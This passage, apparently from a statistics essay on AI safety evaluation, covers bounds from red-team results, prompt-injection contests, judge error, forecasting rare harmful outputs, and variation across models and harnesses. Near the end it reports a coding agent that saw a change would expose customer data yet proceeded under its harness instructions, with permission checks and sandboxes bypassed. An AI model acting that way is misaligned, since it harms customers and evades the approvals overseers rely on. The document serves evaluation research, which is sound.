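Suppose 20 attackers test an assistant and none succeeds. If a share q of the population would succeed under the same conditions, and the 20 are random draws, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

So the result is compatible with about one in seven attackers being able to succeed. To bring the bound below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 attackers who all fail, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. Bringing it below 1% requires 299 attackers who all fail.

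The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If the 20 attackers make 100 attempts each instead of ten, the bound is still 13.9%, but it now applies to the share who would succeed within 100 attempts, which is a stronger claim. An analyst who treated the 2,000 failures as independent would get an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per attempt. That bound would be far too low if 13% of attackers could succeed nearly every time, and a random group of 20 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

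The bound gives little reassurance about the best attacker. If one person in 1,000 can break the assistant, there is a 94% chance that 59 randomly chosen attackers will all fail. If 10,000 people attack it after release, about ten of them could break it.

### Recruits and real adversaries

The bound of 13.9% assumes that attackers are drawn at random, but nobody has a list of future attackers to draw from. Evaluators recruit people who apply, often through bounty programmes or contests. To test its safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, some of whom never took part. Most of them said they had attacked language models before, and some did it full time. The 2025 contest in Zou, Lin and colleagues' *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also relied on expert testers.

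Experts probably have a higher average success rate than the people who will attack an ordinary chat product, many of whom will try once and give up. If every recruit is at least as capable as a typical real attacker, 20 failures support a bound lower than 13.9% on the share of real attackers who would succeed. The evaluator has to defend that assumption about skill separately from the sampling formula. It is harder to defend for the best attacker, because a criminal group may have months to work and more to gain than a contest prize.

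Automated attackers raise a similar problem. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual approaches on the same challenges. Automated approaches usually succeeded more often, but manual ones sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. The type of attacker therefore interacts with the task. An evaluator should treat type as a fixed effect, with individual people or programs nested within it, and report the two types separately, because a pooled average would depend on how many of each the evaluator happened to use. Running one program 10,000 times increases the number of attempts but still samples only one attacker.

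The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the contest with 464 participants. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. Competitions capture some of this adaptation, since participants can revise an attack after watching it fail, but they can't capture how attackers will respond to a defence added afterwards. If a developer fixes every weakness that 20 testers found and their old attacks then fail, the count of zero successes applies only to those attacks. Bounding the share of attackers who could succeed requires new attempts against the new defence.

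In other respects, contestants can have advantages over real attackers. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, though they did not test multi-turn attacks.

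### Attackers who share what works

The formulas for the average and the share also assume that one attacker's success doesn't affect another's. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this assumption with records from Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023 and 2024. Each player wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to break into other players' accounts by sending text to the models guarding them. The game showed players the full text of every attack against them.

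For each attack that a player received, Chen and colleagues selected up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the same time but never reached that player. Within a week, players used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of these unreceived attacks. In 23.2% of the successful hijacks analysed, the attacker had received the text before first using it. Players could have found some of these texts elsewhere, but the comparison makes copying the likely explanation for much of the reuse.

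The players attacked older models in a game that rewarded attacking, so the 23.2% may not apply to attacks on current products, but it is good evidence that attackers learn from each other when they can see what worked. The defenders learned too. When they changed their defences after a break-in, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. A success rate measured before such a change would no longer describe the defence.

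When testers share what they learn, an evaluation has fewer independent attackers. If 20 testers work in four teams and each team pools everything it learns, their failures may count as only four independent failures. The upper bound is then 53%, and it applies to the proportion of teams that would succeed, not the proportion of individuals. After release, sharing can make the proportion of successful attackers much higher than one would estimate from any test of people working alone. If one attacker in 100 can find a working method alone, at least one of 1,000 attackers will almost certainly find one, and others can then copy it.

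Dziemian and colleagues found several groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across models and tasks. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, all from one participant, and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 tasks. Without that participant, the contest might have given quite different results for how widely a single attack can work. An evaluator who wants to know both how often attacks succeed and how strong the best one is could have some testers work alone and others work together, and report the two results separately.

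### The instructions given to attackers

Testers in one exercise usually receive the same instructions, so adding testers doesn't average out the effect of those instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that instructions varied in 13 respects, including length and how precisely they named a risk. They then adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave each version to the same automated attacker, and tested the resulting attacks on five models.

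Of the 20,812 attacks with valid results, 21.7% succeeded when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). On the log-odds scale, a mixed model gave a standard deviation of 0.27 between target models and 0.21 between the risk domains named in the instructions, such as physical and psychological harm. Starting from a success rate of 17%, an increase of one standard deviation would raise the rate to about 21% for models and 20% for domains. Success therefore varied almost as much between domains as between models, although three domains and five models are too few to estimate either standard deviation well.

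The number of attacks makes the evidence about particular features of the instructions look stronger than it is. Examples and definitions varied only between the five original sets of instructions, so any other difference between those five could explain an apparent effect of either, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Length varied between the 45 versions, but the mixed model had no random effect for version. It therefore treated hundreds of attacks from one text as separate evidence about length, which is the fixed-effect fallacy again.

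The same patterns appeared when a stronger model was the attacker, with higher success rates throughout. Both attackers were language models, so the experiment can't establish how much instructions affect people. Until someone measures that, an evaluator could write several versions of the instructions and randomly assign each tester to one.

### Comparing attack success rates

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues define this quantity through a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, and what resources and information they may use. Their definition also includes how the evaluator combines repeated attempts.

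They examined a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method's rate came from generating 392 responses to each harmful request and using a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The second method got a single response per request. If a request succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The comparison therefore can't establish which method is better.

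The same choice can change how two assistants compare. Suppose one gives an unsafe response 70% of the time on 29 of the 200 requests and never on the others, while another does so 10% of the time on every request. Both have an overall unsafe-response rate of about 10%. If an attacker gets 50 attempts at each request and needs only one success, the first assistant fails on 14.5% of the requests and the second on more than 99%.

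Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods with a similar number of attempts, the most successful method reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is only approximate. But anyone who claims that a new method works better should compare it with sending the plain request the same number of times.

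Even with the same number of attempts, a judge can distort the comparison. Let α be the true success rate. The expected measured rate is

(share of successes that the judge detects) × α + (share of failures that the judge counts as successes) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. If both true rates were 10%, the measured rates would be 22% and 36%. False alarms matter more when real successes are rare, as they usually are in tests of well-defended assistants.

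The judge's errors can also differ between attack methods. For example, one method may produce confused responses that the judge wrongly labels as compliant. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates for each system and each method.

### Forecasting the worst request

An assistant evaluated on a thousand harmful requests may later receive millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast how dangerous the worst of them will be. The method uses the fact that a request may have a small chance of producing a harmful response even if every response so far has been safe.

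1. Estimate the probability p that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the top one request in n, where n is the number expected after release.

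The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It implies that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst of 100 requests and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases take it to 6.1 and 4.1, so the forecast p for the worst request is 0.2% with 10,000 requests and 1.7% with 100,000.

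Jones and colleagues compared this method with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, which is close to what a mixed model with a normal random effect does. Both methods used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The normal fit underestimated the true probability 72% of the time, and the new method 34% of the time. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 250 with the normal fit and 50 with the new method. Concentrating on the tail therefore reduces error and makes false reassurance less common, but a forecast can still be far from the truth.

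Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. A smaller test sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

In the misuse experiments, one language model wrote all the requests for each dangerous substance from a single prompt. The 100,000 requests are in effect attempts by one attacker, so the forecast applies to that attacker's worst request, and a different attacker's requests could have a different tail. Jones and colleagues also used the method to predict which of two models would find the more dangerous request for a given budget. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model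 that won more often. They assumed that attackers don't adapt and that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. A newly shared attack would violate both assumptions, and a line fitted to earlier requests could not predict when that would happen.

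## Generalising to unseen models

The 10% unsafe-response rate in the running example comes from one version of one model. If the claim is about that model alone, model is a fixed factor with a single level. But much safety research makes wider claims, for example that a mitigation makes language models safer, or that models become less careful in long conversations. These claims cover models that nobody tested, including some that don't exist yet, so model is then a random factor.

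Model can be a fixed factor even when an evaluation tests several models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out a mixed-effects model for comparing language models that answer the same questions. It treats model as a fixed effect, and questions and their clusters as random effects. This suits someone choosing between five named models who wants to know how those five would do on new questions and doesn't need to generalise to other models.

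### Three intervals from six models

Suppose a developer tries a mitigation on six models, and it lowers their unsafe-response rates by 12, 9, 15, 3, 10 and 11 percentage points. The mean reduction is 10 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the errors are independent.

For a claim about these six models, the only uncertainty comes from measurement. The mean of six independent estimates has a standard error of 0.5/√6, or 0.2 points, so the 95% interval is 10 ± 0.4.

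For a claim about the average model in a wider population, the six models are a sample:

1. The reductions differ from their mean by 2, −1, 5, −7, 0 and 1 points. The squares of these differences add up to 80.
2. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 points. Measurement error accounts for only 0.25 of the 16, so the developer can ignore it.
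3. The mean of six draws has a standard error of 4/√6, or 1.63 points.
4. The 4 is itself an estimate from six models, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It is 2.57 instead of 1.96, which gives 10 ± 4.2.

For a claim about the next model, the developer also has to allow for how far that model may be from the average. That model's deviation from the average has a variance of 16, and the estimate of the average has a variance of 16/6. The standard deviation of the prediction error is therefore √(16 + 16/6), or 4.32 points. Multiplying this by 2.57 gives a margin of 11.1 points, so the interval is 10 ± 11.1.

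| The claim is about | Standard error or prediction error | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| These six models | 0.2 points | 9.6 to 10.4 |
| The average model | 1.63 points | 5.8 to 14.2 |
| The next model | 4.32 points | −1.1 to 21.1 |

The last row is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result for one new model rather than the average over all models. Its lower end is negative, so the data are compatible with the mitigation making the next model slightly worse. Under the same assumptions, the chance of that is about 3%.

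Each of the three intervals is correct for its own claim. A paper that reports 9.6 to 10.4 and concludes that the mitigation "works in language models" has used the wrong interval for that conclusion. A company about to add the mitigation to its own model needs the widest interval, at least until it tests that model. If the test is as precise as those on the other six models, the company no longer needs the prediction.

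As with languages, the average depends on how much people use each model. If the model with the 3-point reduction received 70% of harmful requests and the other five shared the rest equally, the average reduction per request would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 11.4, or about 5.5 points.

### Random slopes

The middle and last intervals are wide because the effect of the mitigation differs between models. A mixed model can represent this with the equation that Yarkoni used for sites:

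y_mx = β₀ + u₀_m + (β₁ + u₁_m)x + e_mx

Here y_mx is the measured unsafe-response rate of model m, and x is 1 with the mitigation and 0 without it. β₀ is the average rate without the mitigation, and β₁ is the average change from adding it. The random intercept u₀_m allows the baseline to vary between models, and the random slope u₁_m allows the mitigation's effect to vary too. e_mx is the measurement error.

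A model's rate with the mitigation minus its rate without it equals β₁ + u₁_m plus measurement error, because the random intercept cancels out. An analyst who gives each model a random intercept but no random slope will therefore report an interval of roughly 9.6 to 10.4, even though the software output lists "model" as a random effect.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* shows this with real data. In its first experiment, six models either received a complete word pair or supplied the second word themselves, and were then asked where that word had come from. They did the task either in one turn or in steps over four turns. The second analysis mentioned earlier gave each model a random intercept, and every main conclusion kept its direction and statistical significance.

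Some results hardly changed. In the second experiment, the test statistic for the interaction between feedback and the source of the word was 2,734.1 with model as a fixed effect and 2,734.7 with the random intercept. The refit shows that the conclusions don't depend on how the analyst handles the models' baselines, but it provides little evidence that they would hold for a seventh model.

The effects differed between models. Spreading the task over four turns cut the rate at which Gemma 3 12B miscopied the words it was given from 63.2% to 10.4%, but raised the rate for Gemma 3 27B from zero to 14.6%. The rate fell in five of the six models. The random-intercept analysis gave this effect a z-score of −10.9, which is overwhelming evidence if the responses are the sample. If the models are the sample, a sign test shows that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one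 22% of the time. The sign test ignores the size of each change, but it counts models, the relevant unit for generalising to unseen models. The study limits its conclusions about memory format to the six models it tested.

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) makes a similar choice for a different purpose. Its main model has random intercepts for brand, language, model provider and prompt, and leaves all interactions in the residual. It can estimate how much sentiment scores differ between providers on average, but not whether changing the language has the same effect with every provider. The study warns against treating the residual as pure noise between repeated runs.

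*DEPART* (2026) includes a random slope in its analysis of seven models in 54 languages. A model's tokenizer splits text into the units the model reads, and one of the predictors is how many of these units the tokenizer uses per word. Different tokenizers put different languages at a disadvantage, so each model has its own slope for this predictor. A single slope for all seven models came out near zero because some of the separate slopes were positive and others negative. Similarly, if a mitigation helped half of all models and harmed the other half equally, its average effect would be zero, and anyone who saw only the average would conclude that it did nothing.

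### Slopes that depend on the baseline

An analyst should check whether something already known about the models explains the differences between their slopes before treating those differences as random. Suppose the six unsafe-response rates without the mitigation were 16%, 12%, 20%, 4%, 13.3% and 14.7%. The reductions of 12, 9, 15, 3, 10 and 11 percentage points would then be three quarters of the baseline in every model.

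The effect varies a great deal in percentage points, but it is the same proportion of each model's baseline. The 3-point reduction looked like a near-failure, but that model's baseline was only 4%. For a new model with a baseline of 8%, the developer should predict a reduction of about 6 points. The interval from −1.1 to 21.1 would be a poor guide, since a rate of 8% can't fall by 21 points.

Real data would not fit this neatly, and with six models a pattern could easily appear by chance. But unsafe-response rates can't go below zero, so reductions measured in percentage points will usually be smaller in models that were already safe. An evaluator should check the effect as a proportion of the baseline rate, or on the log-odds scale, before concluding that a mitigation works in some models and not in others.

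### Few models

Safety papers often test only a few models, and the intervals widen quickly as that number falls. In the table, the standard deviation between models stays at 4 points and only the number of models tested changes.

| Models tested | Multiplier | Interval for the average model | Interval for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 9.9 | ± 19.9 |
| 6 | 2.57 | ± 4.2 | ± 11.1 |
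| 12 | 2.20 | ± 2.5 | ± 9.2 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 1.9 | ± 8.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0 | ± 7.8 |

Going from three models to six removes almost half the width of the prediction interval. Beyond about 12, adding models narrows it very little, because the remaining width comes from real differences between models. The interval for the average model keeps shrinking towards zero, so a large study can estimate the average very precisely while the result for the next model remains uncertain.

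With six models, the standard deviation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 9.8 points if the reductions are normally distributed. One model can have a large influence. Without the model that improved by only 3 points, the other five have a mean reduction of 11.4 and a standard deviation of 2.3, and the prediction interval becomes 4.4 to 18.4. That interval rules out harm, but it does not contain the result for the omitted model. A developer might leave out a model simply because it is expensive to run.

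In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns against conventional cluster-robust standard errors when clusters are few, and recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses. With six models, the simplest option is to report all six results, so readers can see that five are between 9 and 15 points and one is 3.

### Partial pooling

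A developer who wants the effect in each of the six models could estimate each effect separately (no pooling) or assume that all six effects are equal (complete pooling). Partial pooling lies between these and uses the shrinkage formula given earlier.

In the example, the estimates are so precise that pooling hardly changes them. The weight on each model's own result is 15.75/16, or 0.98, so the 3-point reduction becomes 3.1. If the developer had run much smaller tests and obtained the same six numbers with standard errors of 3 points, measurement error would account for 9 of the 16 units of variance and leave 7 for real differences. The weight would be 7/16, or 0.44, so the estimate of 3 would rise to 6.9 and the estimate of 15 would fall to 12.2.

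Partial pooling can also update a prediction for a new model. Before any test, the best guess for its reduction is the average, 10 points. Suppose a quick first test gives 2 points with a standard error of 4, equal to the standard deviation between models. The new estimate is then 6 points, halfway between 10 and 2. As the developer collects more data on the new model, the other six models have less influence on the estimate.

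If the mitigation fails in one model, partial pooling will understate the failure by moving that model's estimate towards success, and the shift will be largest when the test was small. An evaluator should therefore report the separate estimates as well, and should retest a model with a worrying result instead of relying on the average of the others to correct it.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies partial pooling to AI evaluations. One example compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks grouped into two domains, coding and reasoning. The fitted statistical model nests benchmarks within domains and domains within language models, and it draws the two language models' overall levels from a common distribution.

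Two models provide almost no information about how much models differ in general. In the classical calculation, the multiplier for two models is 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by adding prior information. Here the prior puts 95% of its probability on a standard deviation between models of less than about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. This prior may be a sensible way to stabilise the estimates for the two models, which is the purpose of the analysis. But if someone used the analysis to predict results for a third model, the prior would largely determine the width of the prediction interval.

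Another of their examples uses 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, to estimate whether more reasoning effort improves performance. The effect of reasoning is estimated separately for each model at each level of difficulty. More reasoning clearly helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones. Each effect has a separate prior centred on zero, with no shared average, so the results for o1 and o3-mini can't inform a prediction for a fifth model. To make that prediction, a developer would have to add a common mean, like β₁ in the mitigation example.

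Luettgau and colleagues also expect similar models to perform similarly. They suggest using earlier results from the same model family or developer to choose priors, and list predicting an untested model's performance from results for related models as a possible extension. None of their worked examples includes a level for model family.

### Models chosen on purpose

Messing treats models as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. Only the second reason makes the effect fixed. A research team can deliberately choose six popular models and still conclude that a mitigation works in language models generally. That conclusion covers models the team didn't test, and the deliberate choice makes it harder to defend the assumption that the six resemble the rest.

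The analysis should also treat each factor as it is labelled, whether fixed or random. One version of Messing's interval adds variance for new judge models even though the equations treat the judge models as fixed. In simulations, this interval contained the average for a fixed panel 99% to 100% of the time, so it was wider than a claim about that panel required, as Messing acknowledges.

Choosing models deliberately can bias the result in either direction. Researchers tend to pick well-known models from large developers, which have probably had more safety training than the average model available for download. A mitigation might have little left to fix in these models, or it might work better in them because it relies on a model following instructions closely. The developer can't tell from the six results which is true, and adjusting the standard error wouldn't help. The developer could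 limit the claim to recent models from large developers, and test a few small or obscure models to see whether it holds more widely.

### Families of models

Models are hard to treat as exchangeable because evaluators know a lot about how they are related. Some models are different sizes of the same design, some started from another model's weights, and some were trained on another model's responses. Most were also trained on much of the same web text.

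A feature that all the tested models share is a problem only if the next model lacks it. If all language models are vulnerable to a certain phrasing because of what people write online, testing six of them can demonstrate the vulnerability. But if the tested models share something the next one lacks, their results will agree closely and make the population look more uniform than it is.

Four of the six models in the memory study are versions of Gemma 3, in two sizes, each with and without extra training for running at lower numerical precision. The other two are Llama models. Because the six models come from only two families, the effective sample size for a claim about language models in general may be closer to two than to six.

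Suppose the six models in the mitigation example belong to three families, with reductions of 3 and 9 in one, 10 and 11 in another, and 12 and 15 in the last. The family averages are 6, 10.5 and 13.5. Their mean is still 10 and their standard deviation is 3.8, but there are only three independent units, so the multiplier is 4.30. The interval for the average family is 10 ± 9.4, or 0.6 to 19.4, compared with 5.8 to 14.2 when the six models are treated as independent. A mixed model for these data would have a random slope for family and another for model within family.

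Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the same problem on a far larger scale, using scores on six benchmarks for over 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Many of these models are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, and warn that it makes estimates look too precise and biases results towards the dominant families. For example, if 4,000 models came from 100 bases, 40 from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would be about as informative as 195 unrelated models.

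Hardy and colleagues then divided the variance in scores among its sources. The benchmark accounted for 43%, because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor who submitted a model accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4%, and its type of tuning or deployment for 2%. "Contributor" covers everything that tends to go with a particular source, including training data, tuning methods and how well the source documents its models. Because contributor explained more of the variance than architecture on this leaderboard, an evaluator who wants a varied sample of models should probably look for different developers before different architectures.

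The same analysis gives a real example of an unstable slope. On average, larger models scored higher, but the gain differed across benchmarks, contributors and architectures. Hardy and colleagues summarise the stability of the average slope as

β² / (β² + total variance of the random slopes)

For the mitigation example, the index would be 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86. For the effect of size on leaderboard scores it was 0.53, so the standard deviation of the slopes was almost as large as their average. If the slopes were normally distributed, scores would fall as models grew in about one in seven new combinations of benchmark, contributor and other features. When the researchers instead estimated a general ability underlying all six benchmarks, a similar index for the effect of size was 0.97. An effect can therefore be stable across models for one outcome but unstable for another that seems closely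 related.

These are capability tests of openly available models, so the percentages may not apply to safety tests or closed commercial models. The dependence between related models probably applies there too, since a fine-tuned model can inherit its base model's refusals and weaknesses as well as its knowledge.

### From one version to the next

The next model is often a new version of the one already tested. It has more in common with its predecessor than an unrelated model does, but the evaluator has still tested only one version. As with Yarkoni's single video, the data can't show how much results vary between versions, so the evaluator has to estimate that variation from other data or assume a value. Suppose an assistant's unsafe-response rate is known to be 10%, the release threshold is 12%, and rates typically move up or down by 3 points from one version to the next, with no trend.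 The next version then has about a 25% chance of exceeding the threshold.

A developer with results for several versions can do better, but shouldn't treat the versions as exchangeable, because they come in a known order, like temperature settings. Suppose five successive versions had unsafe-response rates of 20%, 16%, 15%, 11% and 10%, all measured precisely. If the developer ignores the order, the prediction for the sixth is 14.4%, with an interval from 2.1% to 26.7%. Treating the changes between versions (−4, −1, −4 and −1 points) as the sample instead gives a prediction of 7.5%, with an interval from 1.3% to 13.7%.

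The second prediction is more sensible, but it depends on the next change resembling the earlier ones. A new training method, a new set of tools or a decision to make the assistant refuse less often could break the pattern, and the last of these might raise the rate even if nothing went wrong.

OpenAI's 2026 study of simulated deployment, described earlier, gives some evidence about real versions. Overall, the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's at least as well as the simulations did, so the last version's rate is a reasonable first guess. But that rate can't reveal a large change, which is the most important thing for a safety evaluation to catch. The study covered only one developer's models and misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, so it provides little evidence about how refusals of harmful requests change.

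Developers may also train a successor on requests that earlier models failed, which can improve its scores on those requests more than its behaviour on new ones. Lin writes that researchers who give language models psychological tests may need to show that a test measures the same thing in two versions before they interpret a difference in scores as a difference in the trait. A safety test does not measure the same thing in a version that was trained on its requests.

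Providers can change a model version without renaming it. Lin regards these silent updates as the greatest threat to reproducing a result, worse than the randomness that remains at temperature zero. Lin suggests requesting an exact version through the API, recording the date of every query, and limiting claims to the models, versions and dates tested. Lin also treats results as specific to one model unless independent evidence shows otherwise, and cites a comparison on 11 text-classification tasks in which no model family was consistently best.

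An evaluator can measure the change between versions directly by writing fresh requests and sending them to the old and new versions at the same time. Neither version has trained on these requests, and any unusually difficult ones affect both. Suppose the old version fails on 10% of the original 200 requests and the new one on 4%, but on 200 fresh requests the rates are 11% and 9%. The improvement is 6 points on the original requests and only 2 on the fresh ones, which suggests that much of the original improvement came from training on the test. The evaluator has to run this comparison before the provider withdraws the old version.

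## Generalising to unseen deployment configurations

Comparing two versions of a model on the same requests isolates the change in the model only if everything around the model stays the same. In use it often doesn't. A deployment configuration is the set of choices, apart from the model, that a company makes when it puts an assistant into a product:

- the system prompt, which might tell the assistant to answer only banking questions, or to finish every task without asking for permission
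- the tools, such as a browser or a customer database
- the control loop, which determines how often the software calls the model, what it keeps between calls and when it stops
- the temperature and the amount of reasoning
- the safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests or a rule that a person must approve risky actions
- access and resources, such as an internet connection, memory and a time limit.

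The first three make up the harness.

Configuration is a fixed factor when a company tests an assistant in the exact configuration it will sell, because the claim covers only that configuration. It is a random factor when a developer sells access to a model, because customers will write their own system prompts and connect their own tools. The running example has only one configuration, so its data can't show how much the 10% unsafe-response rate would vary between configurations.

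Most safety evaluations have the same limitation. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) notes that the vast majority test the model by itself, although companies often deploy it inside agent software. Cost is one likely reason. Six settings with two possible values each give 64 configurations, so testing them all would increase the 2,000 responses in the running example to 128,000.

### Capability scores under different harnesses

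Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, has unusually good data on harnesses. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at its 89 tasks by 17 models under six harnesses. Messing estimated a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points for the interaction between model and harness, which is the important quantity when comparing models.

If an evaluator compares two models under one harness, this interaction contributes √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points, to the standard error of the difference. A gap of less than about 10 points might therefore not hold under other harnesses, however many tasks the evaluator uses. This is one reason Messing's intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs of neighbouring models.

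*How good is your harness?*, another analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that picking the best harness improved scores about as much as picking the best model. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences. They ran two models under three harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, and each model's pass rate varied by at most 8 percentage points (four tasks) between harnesses.

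Some of the effect depends on settings that are rarely reported with a score. *Benchmarks as Software* found that changing the harness on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench lowered the same OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that allowing more time for each task closed the gap. When Anthropic changed only the computing resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same, success rates rose as the limits were loosened, mainly because fewer runs crashed. In a safety evaluation, crashes could instead make the result look better, because an agent that crashes before doing harm may be counted as safe.

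An even larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

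| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Reasoning effort also interacts with the harness, since changing the effort level moves the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about 3 under the Provider Adapter.

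ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Harness is therefore a fixed factor here, and averaging the two scores would serve neither purpose. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations could raise its score.

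Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 both measure capability. A harness that helps an agent finish its work might not change how safely it behaves, so the harness's effect on safety scores needs separate evidence.

### Coding agents under five harnesses

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as coding agents under up to five harnesses. Each of the 212 tasks contains a hazard, such as a dependency that steals passwords, and a program checks whether harm occurred. Each task also has a harmless twin with a similar workflow. A task counts towards a model's safety score only if the model completed the twin in all four attempts, so an agent can't appear safe through incompetence. The harm rate is the share of these tasks on which the agent caused harm at least once in four attempts.

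| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% |

The models' safety ranking depends on the harness. GLM-5.3 was safer than Kimi K3 in Mini-SWE-agent and far less safe in Codex. Competence doesn't explain GLM-5.3's results, because the model completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both harnesses.

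All 11 models ran in Mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The average harm rate is almost the same in the three harnesses, at 57%, 54% and 55%, but a single model's rate varies between them with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points, or 4.2 without GLM-5.3. So most of the variation is interaction between model and harness, though some of it is chance, since each task had only four attempts and the set of tasks that counted differed slightly between harnesses.

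Feng and colleagues suggest that one cause is Codex's system prompt, which instructs the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the query. Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but then cited its instructions to work without approval and went ahead. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. These examples show that the instruction can matter, but not how often it does. For the other eight models tested in Codex, the harm rate was within 7 points of their average in the other harnesses, so the instruction to keep going probably doesn't explain GLM-5.3's 77% on its own.

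The configurations were also permissive. Claude Code skipped its permission checks, and Codex bypassed approvals and its built-in sandbox, although every agent ran inside a separate container. Feng and colleagues therefore claim their rates only for these settings. They did not test agents with the permission checks left on, as a customer might run them.

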